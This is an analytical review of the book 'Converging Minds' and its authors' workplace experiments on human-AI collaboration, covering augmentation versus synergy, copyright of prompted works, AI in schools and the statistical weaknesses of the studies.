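# "Converging Minds" by Aleksandra Przegalińska and Tamilla Triantoro: collaborative AI, creativity and work

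## The book and its case for AI as a partner

*Converging Minds: The Creative Potential of Collaborative AI* (2024), by Aleksandra Przegalińska and Tamilla Triantoro, is about how people can work with generative AI. Generative AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce new text, images, music or other content from patterns in their training data. Przegalińska and Triantoro use "collaborative AI" to mean AI that a person uses as a partner to add to their own abilities, while keeping the final decision. They contrast this with replacement, where AI does a task without human involvement. Their examples come from art, science, business and education, and from their own experience of writing the book with chatbots.

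### The authors and the editions

Przegalińska is a professor at Kozminski University in Warsaw and holds a doctorate in the philosophy of AI. From 2016 to 2019 she did research at the Center for Collective Intelligence of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Kozminski University's *Converging Minds* (2024), a notice of the Polish edition. Triantoro is an associate professor of business analytics and information systems at Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, where she studies how AI changes the way people think, work, learn and trust technology. Their joint research began with which employees would accept an AI assistant. Quinnipiac University's *Professor researches improvement of human-AI collaboration* (2022) describes a project on how personality and cultural background affect that acceptance. They later ran experiments on people doing office tasks with AI.

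CRC Press published the book on 17 June 2024, according to a German library record, and the authors presented it a week later at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. The University of Southern Indiana's catalogue gives its length as 158 pages plus front matter. The publisher's page lists five chapters, two case studies and an epilogue. The chapters cover, in turn, research and education, the technology of generative AI, the future of work, social and political effects, and the future of collaborative AI. According to the OAPEN library's record, only Chapter 1 is open access. It contains the core of the argument.

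A Polish edition followed in November 2024, with a chatbot called BookBot that answers readers' questions about the text. The bookseller Booktopia dates a paperback to May 2026 but labels it edition 1, so it is probably the 2024 text in a new binding. CampusAI, which published the Polish edition, sells training in the use of AI, and both authors have ties to it. Przegalińska sits on its programme board, according to *Jak zostać ludzkim jednorożcem w erze algorytmów?* (Jaskowska, 2024), a chapter-by-chapter review of the Polish edition. Triantoro sits on the scientific board of CampusAI's Human+AI Institute, according to her Quinnipiac University staff profile, *Tamilla Triantoro*. One of the book's two case studies describes how the CampusAI platform was built. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they give the authors an interest in the idea that workers who learn to use AI will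 prosper.

### The argument of Chapter 1

Przegalińska used the term "collaborative AI" before the book. Her *Collaborative AI* (2022) takes the term from work by Koch and by Koch and Oulasvirta, and relies on Thomas Malone, an MIT management scholar who writes about people and machines thinking together. In her account, Malone thinks AI should become expert in specific tasks, and people could then make better use of their own talents, such as synthesizing knowledge. She defines synergy as cooperation that generates "added value that would not have existed" without it.

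In Chapter 1, Przegalińska and Triantoro argue that people and AI have complementary strengths. People have intuition, emotion and lived experience, while AI has computing power, recognises patterns, and can process and generate content on a large scale. AI lacks the emotional depth that people draw from their personal histories and cultures, and it calculates which word is likely to come next without understanding what it writes. Przegalińska and Triantoro expect the combination to raise creative work to "unprecedented heights", and conclude that AI should augment people, not replace them. They add that a person should always make the final decision, because AI does not understand such things as empathy, social justice and moral responsibility.

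The book's argument is weakest where it moves from saying that humans and AI have different strengths to saying that those strengths are complementary. Different strengths add up only if each party does the part it is good at and somebody can tell whose contribution to keep. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about research, where complementary abilities make a better joint result possible but do not guarantee it. Przegalińska and Triantoro also describe AI inconsistently. In one passage they pair human emotion with the machine's logic and precision, and about ten pages later they warn that the same machines make up facts.

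In the book's introduction, Jaskowska reports, the authors distinguish five forms of collaboration:

- **Parallel:** the person and the AI do separate tasks towards a common goal.
- **Contributive:** the AI strengthens and extends what the person can do.
- **Team:** the AI works alongside people as an equal member of the group.
- **Hybrid:** the work mixes elements of the other forms.
- **Synergic:** the person and the AI respond to each other continuously, in repeated rounds.

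Treating AI as an equal member of a team is hard to reconcile with the rule that a person always decides. In *Collaborating with Artificial Intelligence*, Chung (2026) objects to the term "collaboration" for related reasons. Chung argues that collaborators are comparably capable, willing to take part and in a position to make decisions from the start, and that researchers who speak of human-AI collaboration don't address whether the AI is willing. By that standard, the book's "partner" is closer to an adviser or a tool. Most of the book's practical advice would still apply if the word were changed, though, and the question of whether people do better work this way would remain.

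### The "Converging Minds" paradigm

At the end of Chapter 1, Przegalińska and Triantoro explain that the title refers to a way of working in which "hybrid cognitive models" combine human intuition with machine analysis. They imagine researchers, policymakers and artists using these models to explore scenarios and try out ideas.

In their research example, a scientist asks the model a complex question, perhaps about climate change or medical diagnosis. The model returns a range of hypotheses backed by data and probabilistic reasoning. The scientist then refines these using intuition, ethical considerations or the current scientific consensus, all of which, the authors suggest, the model might not fully grasp.

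The example is hypothetical, and it leaves the word "hybrid" unclear. Przegalińska and Triantoro define the hybrid model as including human intuition, yet in the example the scientist stands outside the model and corrects its output. This is a reasonable way to work, but it looks like an expert reviewing a chatbot's output rather than a new kind of mind.

Scientific consensus is also an odd thing to list as a human contribution, because a model trained on the scientific literature has already absorbed much of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the risk that human and machine judgements share the same errors because both rely on the same papers, datasets or conventional assumptions, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. A scientist who checks the model's hypotheses against the consensus may be relying on the same literature that produced them. Intuition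 from laboratory work, or knowledge of how a particular instrument tends to go wrong, would be a better example of what the person adds.

### Trust and the final decision

The arrangement depends on the scientist knowing how far to trust the model. Przegalińska and Triantoro treat trust as a spectrum. It should vary with the task, the stakes and the model's limitations, and change as models improve and people gain experience with them. A teacher should verify an AI summary of a historical event before using it in class, and a scholar who has a model interpret data needs to supervise it closely.

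The main reason for caution is hallucination, generative models' tendency to produce false or misleading output that reads well. Przegalińska and Triantoro write that a hallucination in a financial model could lead to disastrous investments, and a factual error in a legal brief could compromise the case. They see an upside in advertising, design and strategic planning, where a model that departs from the norm may offer ideas a person would not have had. They want professionals to learn the limits of their tools and check output against human expertise, in a relationship of "critical collaboration rather than blind reliance".

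This is sound working advice, but the point about brainstorming confuses surprise with falsehood. An invented sales figure in a pitch is an error, unlike an unexpected slogan, and it does harm just as it would in court. People may need to be loose with ideas and strict about facts in the same creative session. Checking against expertise also requires someone who has it, which is a problem for the students and beginners the authors hope AI will help.

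Przegalińska and Triantoro argue that people should keep the final say because of what AI cannot yet do. They write that AI "cannot yet replace" human depth of understanding, ethical reasoning and critical thinking, and that moral considerations are "currently beyond" its understanding. If the rule rests on what machines could not do in 2024, it gets weaker as models improve. A rule based on accountability would last longer, because somebody has to answer for a decision and a machine cannot be punished or made to resign. They come close to this argument when they mention moral responsibility, but they present it as another thing AI fails to understand.

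### A prediction, a recommendation and an empirical claim

"The role of AI is not to replace but to augment," Przegalińska and Triantoro write in Chapter 1. This could be a prediction that AI will not replace people, a recommendation that it should not, or an empirical claim that a person and an AI work better together. All three appear in the book, and the authors move between them without saying so, although each needs a different kind of support.

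Przegalińska and Triantoro make the prediction most plainly in Chapter 3, where, by Jaskowska's account, they expect AI to support workers more than fully replace them, though they grant that some jobs may go, particularly in manufacturing and customer service. Parts of Chapter 1 count against the prediction. They worry there that cheap AI-generated work will displace artists. They also expect AI to permit smaller research teams and to let a solo researcher handle tasks that used to require several specialists. AI helps that researcher, but it can come close to replacing the specialists who are no longer hired.

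The recommendation predates both the book and ChatGPT. In a January 2022 interview, summarised in *Collaborative AI will Transform How We Work* (Back, 2022), Przegalińska said that AI should extend and support what people do, not replace it. She described this as the aim of a research grant that had just begun. Jaskowska reports that in the book Przegalińska and Triantoro go further and reject the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought. They consider collaboration more useful and less risky.

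Even if a person and an AI together produce better work than either could alone, it does not follow that people should work in pairs with AI. An employer might find that the AI alone is nearly as good and costs a twentieth as much, and conclude that the small gain in quality is not worth a salary. To rule out that conclusion, the book needs a premise about values, such as that quality matters more than cost or that work is good for the people who do it.

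Such a premise can support the recommendation even where the empirical claim is false. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A court could insist on a human judge even if software made fewer mistakes on its own. The prediction does not follow from the empirical claim either, because whether employers replace people depends on wages, law and what customers will tolerate, as well as on the quality of the work.

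### How to test whether the pair works better

Experiments bear most directly on the empirical claim, and a proper test needs three measurements on the same task. Call the performance of the person alone H, that of the AI alone A, and that of the two together HA. Vaccaro and colleagues use these comparisons to separate two outcomes:

- **Augmentation:** HA is higher than H. The person does better with AI than without it.
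- **Synergy:** HA is higher than both H and A. The pair beats the person alone and the AI alone.

When researchers measure errors, lower numbers are better, so *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions (2026)* defines complementarity, another word for synergy, as a team error lower than that of either the human or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which two tasks had very different outcomes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

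| Task | H | A | HA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | Augmentation without synergy |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | Synergy |

People who judged hotel reviews did 14 points better with the AI's help, but the AI did better still on its own. A study that compared only people working with the AI and people working alone would have reported a success.

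Vaccaro and colleagues observe that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would simply use the better of the two. Przegalińska and Triantoro use the word "synergy" repeatedly in Chapter 1. The most concrete figure they offer there is from a Boston Consulting Group study in which, as they report it, groups with GPT-4 performed 40% better than groups without it. That compares HA with H. It is evidence of augmentation, and without a score for GPT-4 alone it cannot show synergy. (Malone, whose ideas Przegalińska drew on in 2022, is one of the three researchers who insist on the distinction.)

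Researchers could test the book's example of the scientist by giving the same question to scientists alone, to the model alone and to scientists with the model, then counting how many hypotheses from each group survived an experiment. This comparison isn't possible for some of the book's other subjects, such as student learning, where there is no sensible AI-alone score. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning? (2026)*, a review of research on chess, recommends that researchers in such cases speak of augmentation and not claim synergy.

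A result that favours collaboration may also stop holding as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* gives a mathematical model in which AI can pass two thresholds as its capability grows. Above the augmentation threshold it is strong enough to help the person, and above the automation threshold it does better without the person. Synergy is possible only if the augmentation threshold is the lower of the two, and the gap between them narrows as the person's information and the AI's overlap more. This lends some support to Przegalińska and Triantoro's starting point, because a person who knows things that the AI does not can remain useful to it for longer. But the automation threshold exists even when the overlap is small, so a pair that beats the AI alone in one year's experiment may lose to a stronger model in the next.

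## The book's examples, and how it was written with AI

Przegalińska and Triantoro's longest examples in Chapter 1 are three works of art. People and software divided the work differently in each, and only one clearly shows the kind of exchange the authors recommend.

### Three works of art

"Edmond de Belamy" is a blurred, dreamlike portrait that the Paris art collective Obvious made in 2018 with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Obvious fed it 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century. The generator network produced new images in their style, the discriminator network evaluated them, and the generator adjusted in response. After many rounds, the generator produced the picture that Christie's sold for $432,500, far above the estimate.

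Przegalińska and Triantoro first write that the artist provided "the initial input, the vision", which the AI then refined, but a page later they introduce a portrait "not crafted by the hand of a human artist". People did contribute, since somebody at Obvious had to choose the training portraits and pick an image to sell. But by the book's account of the process, no person drew or corrected the face. The rounds of attempt and criticism that look like collaboration took place between the two networks.

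In *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film from 2016, the AI and the people did different jobs. Benjamin, a recurrent neural network trained on science-fiction screenplays, wrote the script. This kind of network generates text piece by piece while keeping track of what came before. Oscar Sharp directed the film, Thomas Middleditch starred in it, and the team shot the script exactly as Benjamin wrote it. *Converging Minds* describes the story as disjointed and the lines as "at times profound and at other times nonsensical".

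Software replaced the film's screenwriter, and people did the rest. Finding a way to perform nonsensical lines is creative work, but nothing the cast discovered on set could go back into the script. The point of the experiment was to leave the script alone, which is the opposite of the authors' advice to check and refine what a model produces. They seem to recognise this, because they credit the film mainly with leading other filmmakers to consider AI as a partner for brainstorming plots or drafting dialogue.

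The album *Hello World* (2017) is the best of the three examples, although Przegalińska and Triantoro introduce it badly, calling it "entirely composed by artificial intelligence" before describing what the musicians did. The French collective Skygge made the album with Flow Machines, a system from Sony's Computer Science Laboratories in Paris that was trained on a large database of jazz, pop, classical and other music. Musicians gave Flow Machines a theme or a mood, and it generated segments of music, which they refined and arranged to produce the final tracks.

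This is collaborative AI in the book's sense, because people worked on the album before and after the software did and were in charge of the result. The heading "The First AI-Composed Album" would have supported the argument better if it had credited the musicians.

None of the three examples can show that using AI made the work better. Nobody made a version of *Hello World* without Flow Machines, or one without the musicians, and the buyer at Christie's may have paid for a historical curiosity. The systems also fit the book's main subject poorly. All three works predate ChatGPT, and users couldn't discuss a draft with the systems behind them, which is much of what people now do with chatbots.

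### What the authors fear for artists

Przegalińska and Triantoro also worry that AI could flood the market with work that sells for a fraction of what a person has to charge, hurting musicians and writers as well as painters. They point out that many artists put their work online for people to look at and never agreed to its use as training data. A model may also reproduce parts of an existing work without its user noticing. Citing an article by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, they suggest that future models may need less data, which could ease some of these disputes. It is hard to see why it would ease all of them, since an artist has as much to complain about if a model picks up their style from ten pictures as from a thousand.

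They also fear that art will become more uniform. Models learn mostly from popular styles, so their output will tend to resemble those styles. Artists who know that a machine can satisfy popular taste in seconds may stop taking risks on anything stranger. And if companies tune their tools for commercial success, the tools could come to determine what counts as good art.

Przegalińska and Triantoro respond by treating AI as something that augments human creativity, but this doesn't solve the problems they have just described. An illustrator who uses AI thoughtfully still has to compete with very cheap pictures, and however she uses her model, it learned from the same work, with or without consent. Collaboration may even contribute to uniformity. If thousands of artists take suggestions from the same few models, their work could grow more alike even though each artist keeps the final decision.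 Researchers have since tried to measure this effect in experiments.

### Who owns a prompted work

Przegalińska and Triantoro think a work made by prompting an AI can deserve copyright. They argue that the result contains human creativity because a person writes the prompt, supplies the guiding idea and sometimes adjusts the model. They treat creativity as a spectrum and compare AI to a painter's brush or a writer's keyboard. In their view, the person who sets the creative direction is the author "in a conceptual sense", and the AI does the mechanical part.

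They contrast this with a 2023 ruling by Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, D.C., that US copyright law protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He lost his appeal in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to take the case, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) that the appeals ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not given its own view.

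Thaler's defeat has little bearing on the book's argument, because he did not claim to have created the picture by prompting, as a person who spends an afternoon steering an image generator could. According to *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, he listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". (Przegalińska and Triantoro call the system DABUS, which is the one Thaler named as an inventor in his patent applications.) In his petition to the Supreme Court, quoted on the Artificial Inventor Project's page *Thaler v Perlmutter*, he asked about works "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person".

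The US Copyright Office addressed that person's case in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Copyright can still cover what a person adds, such as an uploaded drawing that remains visible in the output, or a creative arrangement or alteration of AI material. By that standard, the musicians behind *Hello World* would have a good claim to their arrangements, but somebody who typed a sentence and accepted the first picture would have no claim to the picture.

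The Office's position is more convincing than the comparison with a brush, because an image generator supplies a face, a background and a light source that the painter never thought about, and a brush doesn't. The comparison also fits badly with the rest of the book, which calls AI a partner. If AI is a tool like a brush, the person deserves all the credit, but someone whose partner contributes ideas of its own is the author of only part of the result.

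### Calculators, words and a school ban

Przegalińska and Triantoro have high hopes for AI in schools. They imagine a child in a remote village getting as good an education as one in a big city, from software that adapts to each pupil and can assess how they think. But they also ask, "What do I, as a student, actually learn if AI writes for me?"

Przegalińska and Triantoro begin with the history of the calculator. Teachers once protested that calculators would make pupils lazy and weaken their arithmetic, but calculators are now standard and free pupils to work on harder problems. Przegalińska and Triantoro think generative AI differs in several ways. A calculator does a narrow set of tasks identically for everyone, while a language model can draft an essay on almost any subject and adapt to the person using it. The difference they stress most is that a language model works in words. Numbers,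 they argue, are abstract to most people, so we lose little of our understanding of ourselves when we hand them to a machine. People think in stories and meanings built from words, so a machine that writes for us comes much closer to thinking for us than a calculator does.

Students who rely on AI to put their thoughts into words may lose the ability to reflect, reason and express themselves without it, a danger Przegalińska and Triantoro call "cognitive outsourcing". They worry about its effect on public debate as well as on schoolwork. They find the precedent of calculators only partly reassuring, and ask how many people today can solve complex mathematics unaided.

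The contrast between words and numbers is exaggerated. A pupil who works through a proof thinks as hard as one who writes an essay, and an office worker who lets AI word a routine email loses very little. The reason for doing the task matters more. An engineer needs the answer to a sum, and it makes no difference who does the arithmetic. A teacher sets an essay on the French Revolution so that students learn by writing it, and a student who has a machine write it misses that learning. This supports Przegalińska and Triantoro's fear without assuming that words are special, and it also applies to calculators when the lesson is arithmetic.

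Przegalińska and Triantoro expected schools to accept ChatGPT eventually, as they had accepted calculators after first resisting them. They saw this pattern repeated in New York City, where schools banned ChatGPT in early 2023 and allowed it again at the end of the school year. The reversal doesn't prove that ChatGPT helps pupils learn. School authorities respond to parents and politics as well as to evidence, and a few months were too short a time to find out how a chatbot affects pupils' writing.

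### Writing with AI topic experts

Przegalińska and Triantoro also offer the book itself as an example of collaboration. They worked with what they call AI topic experts, chatbots each set up to act as a specialist on one subject. Both the publisher's description and the CEPS launch announcement say they "created, prompted, and fine-tuned" these experts. In machine learning, fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Przegalińska and Triantoro may be using the term more loosely, because the book gives readers a list of prompts for building their own experts with ChatGPT, and prompting doesn't train the model. A prompt can change a model's focus and tone, but telling a chatbot to answer as an economist doesn't add any knowledge of economics to the model.

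In a passage that Jaskowska quotes from the Polish edition, Przegalińska and Triantoro say they used ChatGPT with Microsoft's search engine Bing to research and generate text, and gave specialist roles to Claude and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They found ChatGPT excellent for producing ideas and a basic structure for the chapters, but less useful where a subject needed nuanced human understanding. According to Jaskowska, they write in the book's introduction that AI can serve as a critic, style enhancer, generator of ideas and subject expert in such work.

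The Polish media scholar Piotr Zawojski describes the process in *Wprowadzenie do rozmyślań o kulturze i sztuce w epoce AI*, the introduction to a collection of essays on art and AI. He writes that Przegalińska and Triantoro consulted the chatbots at successive stages of the work, and that AI was also used in the editing, the translation and the audiobook.

Zawojski admires the experiment, but he found a mistake in the results. In Chapter 1, Przegalińska and Triantoro write that Thomas Fink and Alkim Almila Akdag Salah have used AI "to create mesmerizing artworks". The paper they cite, whose subtitle is given in the chapter's reference list as "Sonifying Paintings with AI", is about turning existing paintings into sound, largely so that blind people and people with very poor sight can experience them. Zawojski suspects that Przegalińska and Triantoro trusted a chatbot's summary and did not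 read the paper, though he puts this as a question and can't prove it.

The chapter has at least one other odd citation. The authors cite a conference paper, *Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, to support a sentence about collaborative AI in creative work, research and content generation. The words "collaborative AI" in the title seem to be the main connection. Scholars were citing papers they hadn't read long before chatbots existed, so neither case shows that AI was to blame. Whatever the cause, two experts on human-AI collaboration missed errors that their own rule about checking AI output against human expertise should have caught.

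The prose has a similar problem. The authors say they tried hard to keep the text from sounding machine-made, but Jaskowska found too much repetition, too many generalities and some phrases typical of ChatGPT. The three art examples support her criticism. The portrait "sparked debates", the film and the album "sparked discussions", and each is then said to inspire others in its field. Zawojski notes that other writers had already discussed these examples many times. A reader could take this as a small example of the uniformity that the authors fear for art, though many people write this way without AI.

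### The "human unicorn"

Przegalińska and Triantoro close the book with two case studies, "Story of a Human Unicorn" and "How We Wrote This Book". Jaskowska describes the human unicorn, an idea from Chapter 3, as the ideal worker of the future. This person is creative, learns quickly, knows a range of AI systems, writes good prompts and runs a team of AI agents much as a manager runs a team of people.

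The other case study is about writing the book, so the "human unicorn" story is almost certainly the one about building the CampusAI platform. Przegalińska was involved in that project herself. According to a press release from CampusAI (2024), she was among the scientists whom its founder, Aurelius Gorski, brought together shortly after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

CampusAI's website also refers readers to *Converging Minds* for a detailed description of the model of collaboration that the company calls the foundation of its activity. The model has three levels: one person working with AI, a team working with AI, and whole organisations sharing AI systems and data with their partners. A case study by somebody who was there from the start can be a useful record of how people built a company with AI, but it is a poor test of whether AI made them better at it, because a participant has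 good reason to remember what went well and there is no equivalent company built without AI for comparison.

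## What the authors' workplace experiments found

At a 2022 conference on information systems, Przegalińska and Triantoro proposed that whether employees accept an AI assistant depends on their personality as well as on the task. They had no results yet, but planned to interview people about which tasks suit AI and then test possible tools. If they were right, a company could adapt an assistant's communication style to each employee.

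### Marketing a chewing gum

Their main experiment dates from the time of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Przegalińska, Triantoro and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Collaborative AI in the workplace* in the *International Journal of Information Management*. The numbers here come from an October 2023 draft, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration*, and may differ from those in the published version.

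The researchers recruited 94 people at a large business school in Poland, from recent graduates to executive MBA students with senior jobs. They randomly assigned 43 to work with a chatbot and 51 to work alone. Everyone played a marketer launching a "neuroactive" chewing gum. They had 45 minutes to name it, analyse its competitors, describe a persona (an imagined typical customer) and write an advertisement. On average they took less than 20 minutes.

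The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, but the researchers set it up to give shorter answers than ChatGPT and to ask the user follow-up questions. They wanted the person and the chatbot to reach a solution through dialogue, much as the book recommends. Three marketing experts, two professors and one professional marketer, then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

### Two theories and a grid

The researchers based their predictions on two management theories. In the resource-based view, a firm's advantage comes from resources that are valuable, rare and hard to copy, so they predicted that firms with advanced generative AI, and firms whose employees have more experience of AI, would have an advantage. The second theory, task-technology fit, is that a technology helps to the extent that its features match what the task demands.

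To apply the second theory, they classified tasks as routine or creative and as simple or complex. Each of the four combinations corresponds to a way AI could be useful, and one part of the campaign represented each combination.

| Task | Type | Use of AI | With chatbot | Alone | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Routine, simple | Automation | 3.10 | 2.09 | 1.13 |
| Competitor analysis | Routine, complex | Decision support | 3.33 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
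| Advertisement | Creative, simple | Creation | 3.17 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Product name | Creative, complex | Innovation | 3.51 | 2.80 | 1.07 |

Some of the task labels are debatable. Inventing a customer seems about as creative as writing an advertisement, and naming a chewing gum isn't obviously the harder job. The researchers asked participants how routine and how difficult they found each task, but the draft doesn't include their answers.

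The chatbot group did better on all four tasks, as the researchers predicted. This is weak evidence for task-technology fit, though, because the theory implies that AI should help more where it fits better. The average effect sizes were nearly the same for creative and routine tasks (about 1.25 and 1.26) and for simple and complex tasks (1.28 and 1.23). The chatbot helped more with some tasks than others, but the grid doesn't predict which.

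### The size of the gain

Across the four tasks, people with the chatbot averaged 3.27 out of 5 and people without it averaged 2.25. Whether this 1.02-point gap is large depends on how much individual scores vary. An effect size accounts for that variation by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

The standard deviation was 0.80 in the chatbot group and 0.54 in the other. Pooling them, with each group weighted by its size, gives the measure called Cohen's d:

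- **Pooled standard deviation:** √[(42 × 0.80² + 50 × 0.54²) ÷ 92] ≈ 0.67
- **Effect size:** (3.27 − 2.25) ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5

The draft's own effect size, calculated from unrounded data, is 1.53. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person with the chatbot would outscore one without it about 86% of the time.

The judges agreed only moderately about what was good. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.464. Krippendorff's cut-off is 0.667, according to the tutorial *Inter-Coder Agreement*. The researchers attributed the level of agreement partly to creative work being subjective.

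Random disagreement among the judges can't explain the gain, because it widens the spread of scores, which tends to shrink the effect size. A shared preference among the judges would be a bigger problem. They marked the competitor analysis for depth and variety and the persona for detail, and a chatbot easily produces detailed text. The gain was smallest for the product name, where they rewarded brevity. The draft also doesn't mention hiding from the judges which answers came from the chatbot group.

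### How much of the work people did

The researchers did not have the chatbot do the tasks alone, so their experiment can show augmentation but not synergy. They could easily have added this comparison by asking the chatbot for 43 campaigns and mixing them in with the others before the judges saw them.

The draft's appendix has one sample from each group, and the chatbot sample makes the omission look important. The participant named his gum "FreshFever", but his advertisement never mentions that name. His persona starts with "The perfect customer for your new chewing gum", which is how a chatbot addresses its user. He seems to have pasted in the chatbot's replies without fitting them together.

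The other sample is by a woman who worked alone. She called her gum "Gum-Boom" and invented Julia, a 22-year-old IT student who trains in ballroom dancing and shares the gum with friends between classes. Julia seems more useful to an advertiser than the man's customer, "someone who values freshness, fun, and excitement in a product". The draft doesn't give either participant's scores, and one sample is weak evidence about the other 42 people who used the chatbot. But if many of them worked as he did, the experiment mostly compared GPT-3.5 with business students.

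The people who worked alone also had nobody to talk to, so some of the benefit may have come from having any partner. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a later advertising experiment that deals with this by pairing some participants with an AI and others with another person.

### A chatbot that asks questions

The chewing-gum experiment can't show whether the chatbot's questions helped, because nobody in it used an ordinary chatbot. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) compared a chatbot that asks questions with an ordinary one, using the newer GPT-4.1. They asked 486 people to find new uses for car parts and, in a second experiment, 640 people to think of products for students. People whose chatbot asked questions had better ideas than people with no AI, with effect sizes of 0.36 and 0.49. An ordinary chatbot produced no measurable gain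 in either experiment.

This supports the design that Przegalińska and Triantoro's team chose, but it also makes their effect size of 1.5 look unusually high, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Maier and colleagues also found that people did at least as well when the AI rewrote a short idea of theirs (0.55 and 0.50). Compared with rewriting, questions led to more varied ideas and a stronger sense of ownership, but took more mental effort.

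Przegalińska later found that an AI can do harm by taking too active a part. *When working closely with AI backfires* describes an experiment she ran with three other colleagues, in which 221 employees in Germany and the Netherlands developed business ideas with GPT-4o. For some, the AI started the conversation, volunteered ideas and acted as an equal contributor. For the rest, it waited for requests and deferred to the person. Those with the more active AI were worse at picking the best idea afterwards, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against 3.24, although the difference nearly vanished when the ideas they chose from were highly original.

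Przegalińska thinks that constant exchanges with the AI broke up people's concentration. She advises using AI only as a consultant when choosing between projects or strategies. This advice fits the book's rule about the final decision better than its idea of AI as an equal team member. When people were writing a plan, by contrast, those who used more of the AI's wording wrote better plans, however active the AI was. They decided for themselves how much to use, so this doesn't prove that the borrowing improved the plans. But it suggests that keeping one's distance from AI is better advice for choosing an idea than for working it out.

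### From better answers to better firms

*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration* concludes that firms can gain a competitive advantage by using AI, and that AI fits the criteria of the resource-based view well. But no firms took part in the experiment, which found that individuals wrote better campaigns with a chatbot. If every agency has the same chatbot, they may all write better campaigns without any of them gaining an advantage over the others.

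Jay Barney, whose work the researchers cite for the resource-based view, has reached the opposite conclusion from the same theory. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, an article with two computer science and business scholars in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he argues that AI is valuable but neither unique to any firm nor hard to copy. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, he gives the example of asking a chatbot for seven toothbrush innovations: "your list of seven is the same as my list of seven".

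Barney's argument is more convincing, at least for a chatbot running on a model that any competitor could also pay to use. The researchers are more convincing when they describe AI as a capability, meaning a firm's skill in using it. Barney also thinks that an advantage can come from how a firm uses AI. Skilled employees could be rare and hard to copy even when the software is not, so the theory most strongly supports the prediction about employees' experience.

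### Experience and creativity

To test that prediction, the researchers asked participants whether they had used generative AI before. Of the 89 who answered, 12 said not at all, 64 a little and 13 a lot. The 13 heavy users outscored the 12 beginners on three of the four tasks, for example by 3.23 to 1.95 on the persona. The researchers concluded that firms now need to train employees in AI to get the most out of it.

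The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the analysis pooled people with and without the chatbot. If nine of the 13 heavy users happened to have the chatbot, but only four of the 12 beginners did, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.36 points on the persona task, more than a quarter of the gap the researchers found. The draft doesn't give the actual split. Heavy users may also have been more curious or better at marketing to begin with. It would be better to test whether the chatbot helped experienced people more than beginners or, as the researchers suggest, to train some beginners and see whether they improve.

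Experience with the chatbot made no significant difference to the quality of product names. The researchers took this as a sign that human creativity may be irreplaceable, and they write in the abstract that humans outperformed AI in creative tasks. They also suggest that AI "may not have a significant impact on the quality of name generation". Their results contradict that suggestion, since people who used the chatbot scored 3.51 for their names, compared with 2.80 for people who didn't. If beginners got good names from the chatbot as easily as heavy users did, experience would make no difference even though the chatbot helped a great deal.

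Their other evidence for human creativity is that people used more varied words than the chatbot. They had saved only ten people's chats, and they dropped three for being too short. The scores, 0.947 for people and 0.883 for the chatbot, seem to be the number of different words in a message divided by its total number of words. Short messages tend to score high on such a measure because they leave less room for repetition. The message "make it shorter please" would score a perfect 1 without being creative.

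### Personality

The team followed up the 2022 proposal with a pilot study of 62 people, which Kovbasiuk, Triantoro and colleagues describe in *The personality profile of early generative AI adopters*. They collected the data in early 2023, with 29 people using a chatbot and 33 working without one. They measured the "big five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions).

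Less agreeable people gained most from the chatbot on the persona task. In the researchers' model, the least agreeable person scores 3.91 with the chatbot and 1.67 without it, while the most agreeable person gains nothing. Yet among people with the chatbot, the least agreeable were also the least inclined to use such technology in future. Conscientious people gained most on the naming task, where the most conscientious person scores 3.98 in the model with the chatbot and 2.47 without it. Openness and extraversion made no significant difference.

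These findings could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested whether each of five traits changed the chatbot's effect on quality in each of four tasks. At the usual 5% threshold, one of those 20 tests would be expected to be significant even if personality didn't matter. Two were, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for so many tests. The scores for the most and least agreeable participants are also estimates at the extremes of a small sample.

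More neurotic people did better on three of the tasks, but the chatbot group happened to be more neurotic than the other group. Judging from the statistics, the researchers left chatbot use out of this part of the analysis, so the higher scores may reflect the chatbot's help rather than neuroticism. Kovbasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance could explain the result.

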